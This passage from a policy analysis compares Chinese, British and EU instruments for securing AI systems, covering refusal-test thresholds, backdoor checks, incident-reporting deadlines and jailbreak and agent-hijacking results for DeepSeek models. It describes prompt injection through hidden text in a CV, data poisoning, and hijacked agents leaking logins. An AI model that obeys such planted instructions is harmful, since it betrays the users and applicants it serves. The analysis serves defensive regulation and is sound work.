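The last column matters because both annexes are only "for reference". The Chinese original, State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), marks them as informative. Of the thresholds, only the 5% limit for data sources and the 90% mark for answers are in the standard's own requirements. The main text says that services should refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others, but the 95% and 5% figures for these appear only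 in the annex.

The provider writes the questions itself. The main bank needs at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. These minimums add up to 1,130, and the provider can distribute the remaining 870 of the required 2,000 as it likes. It must update the banks at least once a month. It also needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which it must update weekly.

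A provider cannot pass by having its model refuse every sensitive question, because the model is also tested on questions it should answer. These must cover China's political system, beliefs, culture, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A chatbot that refused every question about Chinese history would fail, and a model's answers must also satisfy the 90% test.

### A chatbot that fails by three questions

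Suppose a company tests a new text chatbot before filing and gets the following results. The figures are invented.

| Check | Result | Pass mark | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst data source | 3.5% unhealthy | At most 5% | Pass |
| Training data by hand | 3,880 of 4,000 acceptable (97%) | At least 96% | Pass |
| Training data by software | 98.4% acceptable | At least 98% | Pass |
| Answers by hand | 938 of 1,000 acceptable (93.8%) | At least 90% | Pass |
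| Answers by software | 951 of 1,000 acceptable (95.1%) | At least 90% | Pass |
| Questions to refuse | 282 of 300 refused (94%) | At least 95% | Fail |
| Questions to answer | 9 of 300 refused (3%) | At most 5% | Pass |

The model refused 282 questions, three short of the 285 required. Under the annex, a model must achieve every expected result on model output, so good results elsewhere don't make up for the shortfall. After the company retrains it to be more cautious, the model passes on both measures, refusing 288 of the questions it should refuse and 14, or 4.7%, of the harmless ones.

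The test result depends partly on luck. A model that would refuse only 93% of all such questions has about a one in ten chance of reaching 285 refusals in a random sample of 300. A company that drew a fresh sample after each failure would eventually pass without improving anything.

The company must also have a method for detecting backdoors, a record of its backdoor checks, a way to detect malicious inputs, and logs from its monitoring. If the backdoor records are missing, the company fails that part of the assessment regardless of its other scores. The annex doesn't include an independent search for backdoors to test whether the company's records are correct.

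### Content thresholds and resistance to attack

None of the pass marks directly measures resistance to attack. The table groups the main requirements by what they test.

| Subject | Requirement | Figure? |
|---|---|---|
| Political and other content control | Clean data sources and training data, acceptable answers, refusals | Yes |
| Limits on excessive refusal | Answers to legitimate questions | Yes |
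| Model poisoning | Regular checks for backdoors, and action when the provider finds one | No |
| Evasion, prompt injection and data theft | Continuous monitoring of inputs for "injection attacks, data theft, and adversarial attacks" | No |
| Ordinary software security | Audits of code and frameworks, separate environments for training and use | No |

The two subjects overlap a little. A provider could add jailbreaks to its question bank, and the 90% mark would then partly reflect resistance to them. But the test method doesn't require this, nor does it require testers to adapt an attack after a refusal. Providers must, however, explicitly monitor for injection attacks, which Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't mention.

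Filtering training data gives little protection against poisoning, because poisoned text need not contain the illegal or unhealthy content that the filter looks for. A random sample is also unlikely to include it. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a simple backdoor. If an attacker placed that many among 100 million clean ones, a random sample of 4,000 would have about a 1% chance of including any. The standard's rules on origin are more useful. A provider that collects its own data must keep records such as the time and source, so it can later find everything that came from a compromised website.

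Content tests would miss the hidden sentence in the CV, because the model's output, "96", contains no subversion, discrimination or breach of privacy. A recruitment tool could therefore do well in these tests even if every applicant could choose their own score.

The same problem is larger for AI agents, because the test method samples answers and an agent can also do harm through its actions. A hijacked agent could forward a customer's password without writing anything offensive. The standard's duty to monitor inputs would apply if the agent were a public generative AI service, but the standard contains no test of whether an agent follows an attacker's instructions.

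### What Chinese officials and scholars say the rules are for

Chinese official sources say the system aims for both development and security, usually with considerable emphasis on development. According to Xinhua's *China approves amendment to Cybersecurity Law highlighting safe AI development* (2025), legislators wanted to support research and reduce emerging risks. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* reports that members of the legislature's Standing Committee, local governments and members of the public had asked for a law to encourage innovation, strengthen infrastructure and prevent risks.

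TC260, the national committee on security standards, wrote in its 2023 white paper on AI security standards, *人工智能安全标准化白皮书（2023版）*, that generative AI and other new technologies had brought new risks to online ideological security, data security and personal information. The content thresholds follow from the concern about ideological security.

Outside observers describe the same feature more critically. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* introduces a draft of a related standard on training data. The draft's definition of safety includes protecting people from physical harm and preventing disinformation, but also censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering portrayals of China.

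Some scholars' arguments concern issues other than content. An essay translated by the US think tank CSIS argues that regulation should vary with the type and severity of the harm an algorithm causes, and combine targeted supervision with individual rights and accountability. That would be a reason to protect the job applicant, whose loss has nothing to do with public opinion. Pan likewise sees a basic principle for algorithms in general in the right, under China's personal information law, to an explanation of important automated decisions. An applicant could use such a right to ask about a ranking, but this would not make the ranking harder to manipulate.

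### The standard on machine-learning algorithms

GB/T 42888-2023 is closer to adversarial machine learning. CSET's *Information security technology-Security specification and assessment methods for machine learning algorithms* (2021) introduces an early draft and describes it as guidance for developers and a way to assess how susceptible algorithms are to cyberattacks. The final version took effect on 1 March 2024.

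Unlike the content standard, this standard is meant for machine learning in general, so a company could use it for a recruitment tool or a spam filter. It has one chapter on the security of the technology and another on services that use it. Pan explains that the requirements have a basic and an enhanced level. An assessor prepares, writes a plan, carries it out, reaches a conclusion and reports it.

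Much of the text, however, is about recommendation services. According to the contents list in *Information security technology* (2023), a commercial catalogue entry, the two annexes on these services take up about fifteen pages, roughly half the document, while the requirements and assessment methods for the technology take up about seven. The annexes are normative, so they form part of the standard's requirements. The services they cover include personalised feeds, search and filtering, and the ranking of information for users.

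It is hard to establish whether regulators use GB/T 42888. According to Code of China's *Information security technology—Assessment specification for security of machine learning algorithms* (2023), the standard's scope allows them to use it as a "reference for regulatory assessments", but no regulator appears to have relied on it in a public decision. Pan gives it a more modest role, recommending it to companies as a model for their own reviews.

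Industry bodies do cite it, as in the Internet Society of China's 2025 standard on how platforms should manage recommendation algorithms, *互联网平台企业推荐算法管理规范*. Another example is a Sichuan regional standard for assessing AI algorithms, whose drafting was led by an institute of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group. The drafting note from the Sichuan Cyberspace Security Association (2025) lists a chapter on methods for testing adversarial attacks, followed by separate requirements for generative AI and for discriminative AI, such as classifiers. The final text, *人工智能算法安全评估规范* (2025), which the association issued in November, includes the ability to resist external threats in its scope.

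Citations of this kind are evidence that engineers take the national standard seriously, but they are weak evidence about enforcement because association standards are also voluntary. The part of the Chinese system that deals most directly with attacks on models is therefore one of the least binding.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Article 27 of the Cybersecurity Law requires operators to report incidents but leaves the deadlines to other rules. The CAC's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, set short deadlines.

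| Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Operator of critical infrastructure | 1 hour |
| Central party or government body | 2 hours |
| Other network operator | 4 hours |
| Provider that learns of a vulnerability in its network product | 2 days, under separate rules from 2021 |

The first three deadlines are much shorter than the 24 hours NIS2 allows for a first warning, but they apply only to incidents that are at least "relatively major". An incident reaches that level if, for example, it exposes the personal information of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than RMB 5 million. The operator must also submit a fuller report within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

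The hospital with the poisoned staffing model might have to report within an hour if it counts as critical infrastructure and the disruption is large enough. The furniture maker with the manipulated CV would not have to report, because one wrong interview is far below the threshold. The two-day rule is triggered by a vulnerability rather than by damage, so it might still apply to the tool's provider, but only if the authorities accept that a model following instructions in hidden text is a vulnerability.

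### How well Chinese models resist attack

Several organisations have tested Chinese models, and each has an interest in the result. Cisco, an American company that sells AI security products, tested DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek's models that September. CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, whose secretary presented the findings as proof of American leadership. China's CAC backed a public exercise in 2025 in which hackers looked for flaws in Chinese AI products. The organisers want to show that they supervise the industry, but also have reason to avoid embarrassing it.

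| Test | Result for Chinese models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco: 50 harmful requests with an automated jailbreak | R1 complied with 100% | o1-preview 26%, GPT-4o 86%, Llama 3.1 405B 96% |
| CAISI: openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak | R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, complied with 94% | US reference models 8% |
| CAISI: instructions planted to hijack an agent | Agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to obey, on average | US frontier models |
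| Chinese public exercise: 15 models and applications | 281 vulnerabilities, 177 of them specific to large models | None |

CAISI's jailbreak result is the most striking, because the gap between 94% and 8% is too large to put down to chance or small details of the test. The hijacking test is closer to the recruitment example. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. The 12-times figure is harder to interpret, because it would be the same whether the models obeyed 12% and 1% of the instructions or 60% and 5%.

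In Cisco's comparison, Llama 3.1, an American model, did almost as badly as R1, which makes it harder to explain R1's result by nationality. Anyone can download both models, and developers also differ greatly in how much effort they put into safety training. The Chinese exercise confirms that flaws specific to AI are common in Chinese products, but the number of flaws found depends on how many people search and for how long, so it can't be converted into an attack success rate.

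These results are limited evidence about Chinese regulation. The DeepSeek models came out before GB/T 45654 took effect, though its 2024 predecessor already existed. CAISI also ran downloaded copies on its own servers, without any filters DeepSeek adds to its public service, and Chinese rules mainly govern services. However, the standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any further processing, so weak safeguards inside the model also matter for the 90% test.

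The comparison with American models at least shows that numerical thresholds are not necessary for better resistance to jailbreaks, because US law set none. The thresholds are also not sufficient, because a model could meet the annex's threshold by refusing 95% of plain questions and still comply with 94% of the same questions after a jailbreak.

Content control may have had more effect. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The filing rules probably contributed, although Chinese training data could have a similar effect without them. To separate the two causes, a researcher would need to test the same service before and after its filing, using both plain questions and jailbreak prompts.

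A company choosing a model for a recruitment tool should not use country of origin to judge how easily the model can be manipulated. In the CV experiments by Mu and colleagues, two small Chinese models were easier to manipulate than the American Llama 3.1, but GPT-5 Mini, also American, did worse than all three when it used minimal reasoning.

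## Judging which UK and Chinese instruments the EU could adopt

British guidance and Chinese standards are often more specific than EU law, but that alone is a poor reason to copy them. A detailed instrument can have no effect on attacks, or it can depend on institutions that the EU lacks or would not want.

### An early argument for learning from both countries

*Policies of Artificial Intelligence in the EU* (Jameel and Saud, 2022) argues that EU policies have done little to prevent "adversarial AI" attacks and that the EU should learn from the UK and China. The paper deserves credit for raising the subject two years before the AI Act became law. It describes an altered photograph of a hummingbird that a classifier labels as a hammer, reworded text that fools spam filters, and, much like the hidden sentence in the CV, a song containing a command that people cannot hear but a smart speaker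 carries out.

Most of their other examples of adversarial AI, including phishing, ransomware, deepfakes and floods of web traffic, are not attacks on AI. In one example, criminals copied a German government website and stole €10 million in pandemic aid. By contrast, the UK government's *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* covers only risks to AI and excludes risks that stem from it.

The comparison also lacks evidence. Jameel and Saud write that British and Chinese policies are "controlling the adversarial AI attacks efficiently", but they don't say how many attacks either country or the EU had. One of their main cases, the WannaCry ransomware of 2017, also hit British hospitals. The UK was an EU member until January 2020, so the two main EU laws they discuss, the GDPR and the first NIS directive, applied there too.

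They mainly recommend China's 2017 plan and the UK's 2018 AI Sector Deal, which had a budget of £0.95 billion. Both are general plans for developing AI rather than protecting it. They also praise facial-recognition cameras in London and Beijing, although face recognition is vulnerable to evasion and the AI Act restricts its use by police. They do not discuss the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which already named data poisoning and adversarial examples.

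### Later comparisons

Later studies describe the three systems more accurately, but they compare AI regulation in general. *The AI Pentad, the CHARME²D Model, and an Assessment of Current-State AI Regulation* (2025) compares five jurisdictions under the same headings, such as data and energy. It also points out that the main expertise of China's internet regulator is in controlling online content, which matters for adopting any Chinese instrument.

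*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) counts how often official texts mention different kinds of risk assessment, including adversarial testing. This method is repeatable, but it measures what governments write rather than what happens to AI systems. A long, non-binding plan could score higher than Article 15(5), which is binding but only one short paragraph.

None of this work establishes that one country's rules reduce attacks more than another's. The tests of DeepSeek's models come closest, but they cannot isolate the effect of Chinese regulation. Any case for the EU adopting a UK or Chinese instrument therefore has to rest on the merits of that instrument rather than the country's overall record.

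### Why copied policies fail

Political scientists call this kind of borrowing policy transfer, which *Learning from abroad* (Dolowitz and Marsh, 2000) defines as using knowledge about policies or institutions in one political setting to develop them in another. *The Transfer of Policy Failure* (Stone, 2017) sets out Dolowitz and Marsh's three reasons why a transfer may fail. It may be uninformed, because the borrower doesn't know whether or why the policy works in its original setting. It may be incomplete, because the borrower leaves out something the policy depends on. Or it may be inappropriate, because the two settings differ too much.

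Governments can also adopt a policy that has worked badly elsewhere. Stone gives the example of performance-related pay in the US civil service, which other governments kept adopting after studies had found it largely unsuccessful. Officials tend to look first at countries whose language they read, which probably gives British guidance an advantage over Chinese standards in Brussels, whatever their quality.

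Stone adds that governments can learn from others what not to do, and that countries that import a policy usually adapt it rather than copy it whole. Both points are useful here because the best part of a foreign instrument may be a single table or rule.

### Five tests for a transfer

The first test is whether the instrument addresses an identifiable gap in EU law or practice. The second is whether there is evidence that it reduces attacks or at least reveals weaknesses.

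The third test is whether the EU has the legal power to adopt the instrument. Legislators based the 2026 amendment of the AI Act on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules for the internal market. They could use Article 114 again for product requirements, but national security remains the responsibility of member states.

The fourth test is whether the instrument fits fundamental rights and trade rules. World Trade Organization rules require governments not to restrict trade in goods more than necessary and to use suitable international standards where they exist. The last test is how much the instrument would need in resources, including money and the time of the few people who understand both machine learning and security.

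| Instrument | EU gap | Evidence | Legal power | Rights and trade | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed code of practice | Little practical guidance | None published on its effect | Yes, if voluntary | Good fit | Low |
| State testing institute | Too few testers | It finds weaknesses | Yes, outside national security | Good fit | High |
| Attack vocabulary | Undefined terms | None, and hard to measure | Yes | Good fit | Very low |
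| Filing before launch | Authorities know little about products | None on attacks | New law for most systems | Poor fit if it becomes approval | High |
| Numerical thresholds | No agreed meaning of "appropriate" | None on attacks | Through a standard or common specification | Good fit if limited to attacks | Medium |
| Algorithm-security standard | No standard for AI products under the CRA | None published on its effect | Yes, on the Commission's request | Good fit | Medium |

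The ratings are judgements. Almost every instrument is rated lowest on evidence, which is a reason to prefer those that are cheap to adopt or easy to reverse.

### A detailed code of practice

The British code is already being transferred, since ETSI turned it into the European standard EN 304 223. Hall, writing for the UK's technology department in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, explains that companies can refer to the standard in their internal policies, supplier requirements and purchasing. ETSI says in *A world first* (2026) that the text's new status brings "alignment with European legislation, including the EU AI Act".

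This alignment covers content but not legal effect. According to ETSI's *AI Act mapping and gap analysis to ETSI workplan* (2025), the Commission sent its request for AI Act standards to CEN and CENELEC, and ETSI had not started any of its own AI security work in response.

Without legal recognition of EN 304 223, providers can lawfully ignore the standard, and a provider that follows it must still persuade an authority that its recruitment tool meets Article 15.

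The Commission should nevertheless be careful about recognising all of EN 304 223. It says it has already declined to rely on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, because the standard's goals and definitions do not match those of the AI Act. EN 304 223 is open to a similar objection because it keeps the British code's reference to operators' own risk tolerance.

CEN and CENELEC could instead include individual provisions in prEN 18282, such as the duty to warn customers about threats that a developer cannot resolve. ETSI sees no obstacle to such references, and the two sides can already send experts to each other's meetings. CEN and CENELEC should leave out the clause on risk tolerance and the confusing definition of "affected entities".

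The rest of the text would be more useful for systems that are not high-risk, such as the customer-service agent. It could serve as one of the voluntary codes that Article 95 of the AI Act encourages for them. This would still be an uninformed transfer, because there is no published evidence that the British code works. The AI Office could make up for this by asking companies to test their systems before and after adopting the standard.

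### A state testing institute

A body like the UK's AI Security Institute would address a staff shortage in the EU, where a unit of 36 people began enforcing the rules on frontier models. Of the six instruments, the Institute also has the strongest evidence behind it, since its experts have found weaknesses in every system they tested. It is harder to know how much of the later improvement in models came from these tests rather than from the developers' own work.

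*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) is more critical, noting that the British institute's mandate changed twice in 15 months, moving from broad AI safety towards national security. It also notes that the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments, so the EU cannot count on foreign institutes for testing. But the British institute has published its testing software, Inspect, which EU testers can use without waiting for a new institution.

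The EU is already adopting parts of this model. The Commission plans its own evaluation capacity from 2027, and Germany decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an institute inspired by the British one. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, report that it will start with staff from the national cybersecurity office and the network regulator. Its long-term scope is unsettled. They discuss making it a federally owned company, partly because this would give it flexibility over pay.

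The EU has to decide how independent the testers should be of the regulator. Interest groups in Germany want the institute kept separate from regulators so that developers will trust it, and its mandate excludes enforcement. A company has less reason to be open with testers if their findings may lead to a fine. But the British institute depends largely on developers' cooperation, while the Commission can demand access to a model. The EU should keep that power and not copy Britain's reliance on goodwill. A separate evaluation body that sends its results to the AI Office, as the Commission plans, is a reasonable compromise.

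Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, mentions a more ambitious proposal from Hungary to place EU safety teams inside the laboratories. Permanent teams would see more than visiting testers, but they would occupy many of the EU's specialists and might come to share the views of the laboratory staff they work beside.

A copy of the British institute would do little to protect the recruitment tool, because it would test frontier models. Article 84 of the AI Act already provides a better basis for testing such tools. It requires the Commission to designate testing facilities that advise national market surveillance authorities. One of these could specialise in attacks on high-risk systems, such as hiding text in a CV, so that the 27 member states would not each have to hire their own experts.

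### A published attack vocabulary

Article 15(5) names several attacks without defining them, so two companies may describe the same incident in different words. The NCSC's list of seven attack classes and eight attacker goals could help, but the EU already has much of this vocabulary. The draft standard prEN 18282 defines the main attacks, and ETSI has published an "AI threat ontology", a structured set of terms for threats to AI.

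ENISA could publish a table that matches the existing terms with one another and takes from the NCSC only what is missing, mainly the attacker's goals and attacks on hardware. Another complete list would add to the confusion. ENISA could then use the same terms in the CRA incident report form, so that authorities could count reported prompt injections. This would take perhaps a few months and require no new law.

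Martino Lena proposes a public list of developers' decisions rather than of attacks. Developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and they do not have to disclose these as decisions. The list would make these choices visible without telling companies how to make them. The AI Office could try this with signatories of the Code of Practice. For jailbreak tests, the list would help outsiders tell whether a model passed because it was secure or because the testers stopped early.

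### Filing before launch

China's algorithm provisions allow providers to file up to ten working days after launch, but according to the website Tech Jack Solutions, providers of generative AI services file before launch, usually after a consultation. The EU could use filing to learn which products exist and how their providers have tested them, but there is no evidence that Chinese filing has made products harder to attack.

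Article 49 of the AI Act requires providers of most Annex III systems to register them in an EU database before sale. Tech Jack Solutions' claim that the EU has no filing before launch is therefore true only of filings for approval. The entry for the recruitment tool will include its instructions for use. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues note that these must contain information about robustness and cybersecurity, including its limitations. Applicants and researchers should therefore be able to read some of the provider's security claims.

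The weakness is that the provider can choose how to present its test results, for example by giving a success rate without naming the attacks. A fixed form is therefore the most useful thing to borrow from China. IRM UK's *How China Made AI Governance Operational* (2026) argues that China's filing templates translate legal text into instructions for engineers. The Commission, which runs the database, could provide a similar template with fields for the attacks tried, the number of attempts, the number of successes and the date.

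The EU should not adopt China's "public opinion" criterion or any power to block a service because of the content it might produce. *EADC* (2026), a study of how well language models comply with the law, contrasts the EU's emphasis on fundamental rights with China's emphasis on national security and public order. An approval system for chatbots would interfere with freedom of expression, and the EU would need a more specific justification than public order.

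Reviewing every file would also be expensive. As an invented example, if providers registered 5,000 high-risk systems a year and each took five working days to review properly, the authorities would need about 114 full-time reviewers, each working 220 days a year. Inspecting a random sample would cost far less and still give providers a reason to be honest.

A Chinese-style filing duty would add very little for frontier models, because the EU already has something close to it. According to the European Commission, signatories of the Code of Practice send the AI Office a report on each model, along with any available reports from external evaluators.

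### Numerical test thresholds

Chinese pass marks would address a common complaint about Article 15, that nobody knows what level of security is "appropriate", but they mostly measure content rather than resistance to attack. The EU should not copy the 90% and 95% figures or let providers write their own test questions.

The design of the refusal tests is worth adopting because the tests also limit excessive refusal, which Tech Jack Solutions describes as a compliance gap rather than a safety feature. A test for recruitment tools could likewise set one limit on successful attacks and another on honest applicants wrongly flagged.

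Suppose a public laboratory gives a tool 300 CVs with hidden text from a secret pool that it regularly renews, and fails the tool if more than 15 attacks (5%) succeed. If the attempts are independent, a tool with a true attack success rate of 2% has less than a 1% chance of failing, and one with a true rate of 10% has less than a 1% chance of passing. A tool at exactly 5% passes slightly more than half the time. The test therefore separates good tools from bad ones quite reliably, but is of little use for judging tools near the limit. The laboratory would also give the tool 300 honest CVs and fail it if it flagged more than 15.

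The Commission's Joint Research Centre could develop such a test under Article 15(2), but that paragraph does not allow the Commission to impose a pass mark. The Commission would need to have the mark written into a harmonised standard or adopt it as a common specification, and providers could still show compliance in another way.

### A standard for algorithm security

GB/T 42888, China's standard on machine-learning algorithms, is the Chinese instrument most closely related to attacks on machine-learning systems, but it also overlaps most with what the EU is already writing. The draft European standard prEN 18282 covers attacks on AI systems in more detail, and GB/T 42888's annexes on recommendation services would be of little use in a European security standard.

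The Chinese standard has a basic and an enhanced level, which could help small companies if European standards did the same. It also comes with assessment methods, which the EU lacks for EN 304 223. However, these methods may depend on the wider system in which China applies the standard. SESEC's *China's Standardization of Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2025) describes a closed loop in which regulators enforce, industry implements and third parties evaluate. If the EU copied only the standard, it would risk leaving out arrangements that the methods may need.

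The EU can learn from such texts at little expense through SESEC, which posts a European standards expert in China. The French think tank Ifri argues that the EU and China need some common technical standards to leave room for cooperation on AI safety, even though their political aims diverge. Test methods for backdoors are a plausible place to start, because a poisoned model is a problem for its users under either political system.

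The more important European gap is in the CRA. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that none of the CRA's product-specific standards covers AI products, so providers of agents have to assess themselves against general standards designed for other kinds of failure. The Commission could ask the European standards bodies to adapt prEN 18282 for the CRA, which would give an installed spam filter or customer-service agent a suitable standard even though it is not high-risk. This would probably improve security more than translating GB/T 42888, and the standards bodies could still consult the Chinese text.

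### The case against borrowing

The EU may not need any of these instruments. Momcilovic and colleagues count at least 20 duties in the AI Act that concern security, safety or robustness, and the UK has no equivalent to Article 15. On this view, the EU's problem is that its cybersecurity standard is late, it has few testers and its authorities have barely started to enforce the law. In *From Code to Compliance*, Soder and Prović (2025) similarly expect the success of the Code of Practice for general-purpose models to depend on political will and the institutional capacity to enforce it.

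New instruments could make these shortages worse. Most of the people who could adapt a British code or design a Chinese-style test are already writing prEN 18282 or evaluating models. Providers that already have to follow the AI Act, the CRA and the GDPR would have another document to read. If the EU has to choose between creating a new filing system and finishing the standard before December 2027, it should put the standard first.

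This is a strong argument against borrowing new duties, but a weaker one against borrowing methods and expertise. A public testing tool, a fixed reporting form or a few provisions from EN 304 223 could help the EU apply its existing law. Adopting them would also take less work than writing equivalents from scratch.

The argument also leaves out systems on which the AI Act imposes no security duty, such as the customer-service agent, and better enforcement cannot help there. Neither the UK nor China offers a ready-made solution, since the British code is voluntary and China's AI security standards are only recommended. If the EU wants a binding requirement that such agents resist attack, it will have to write most of it itself.
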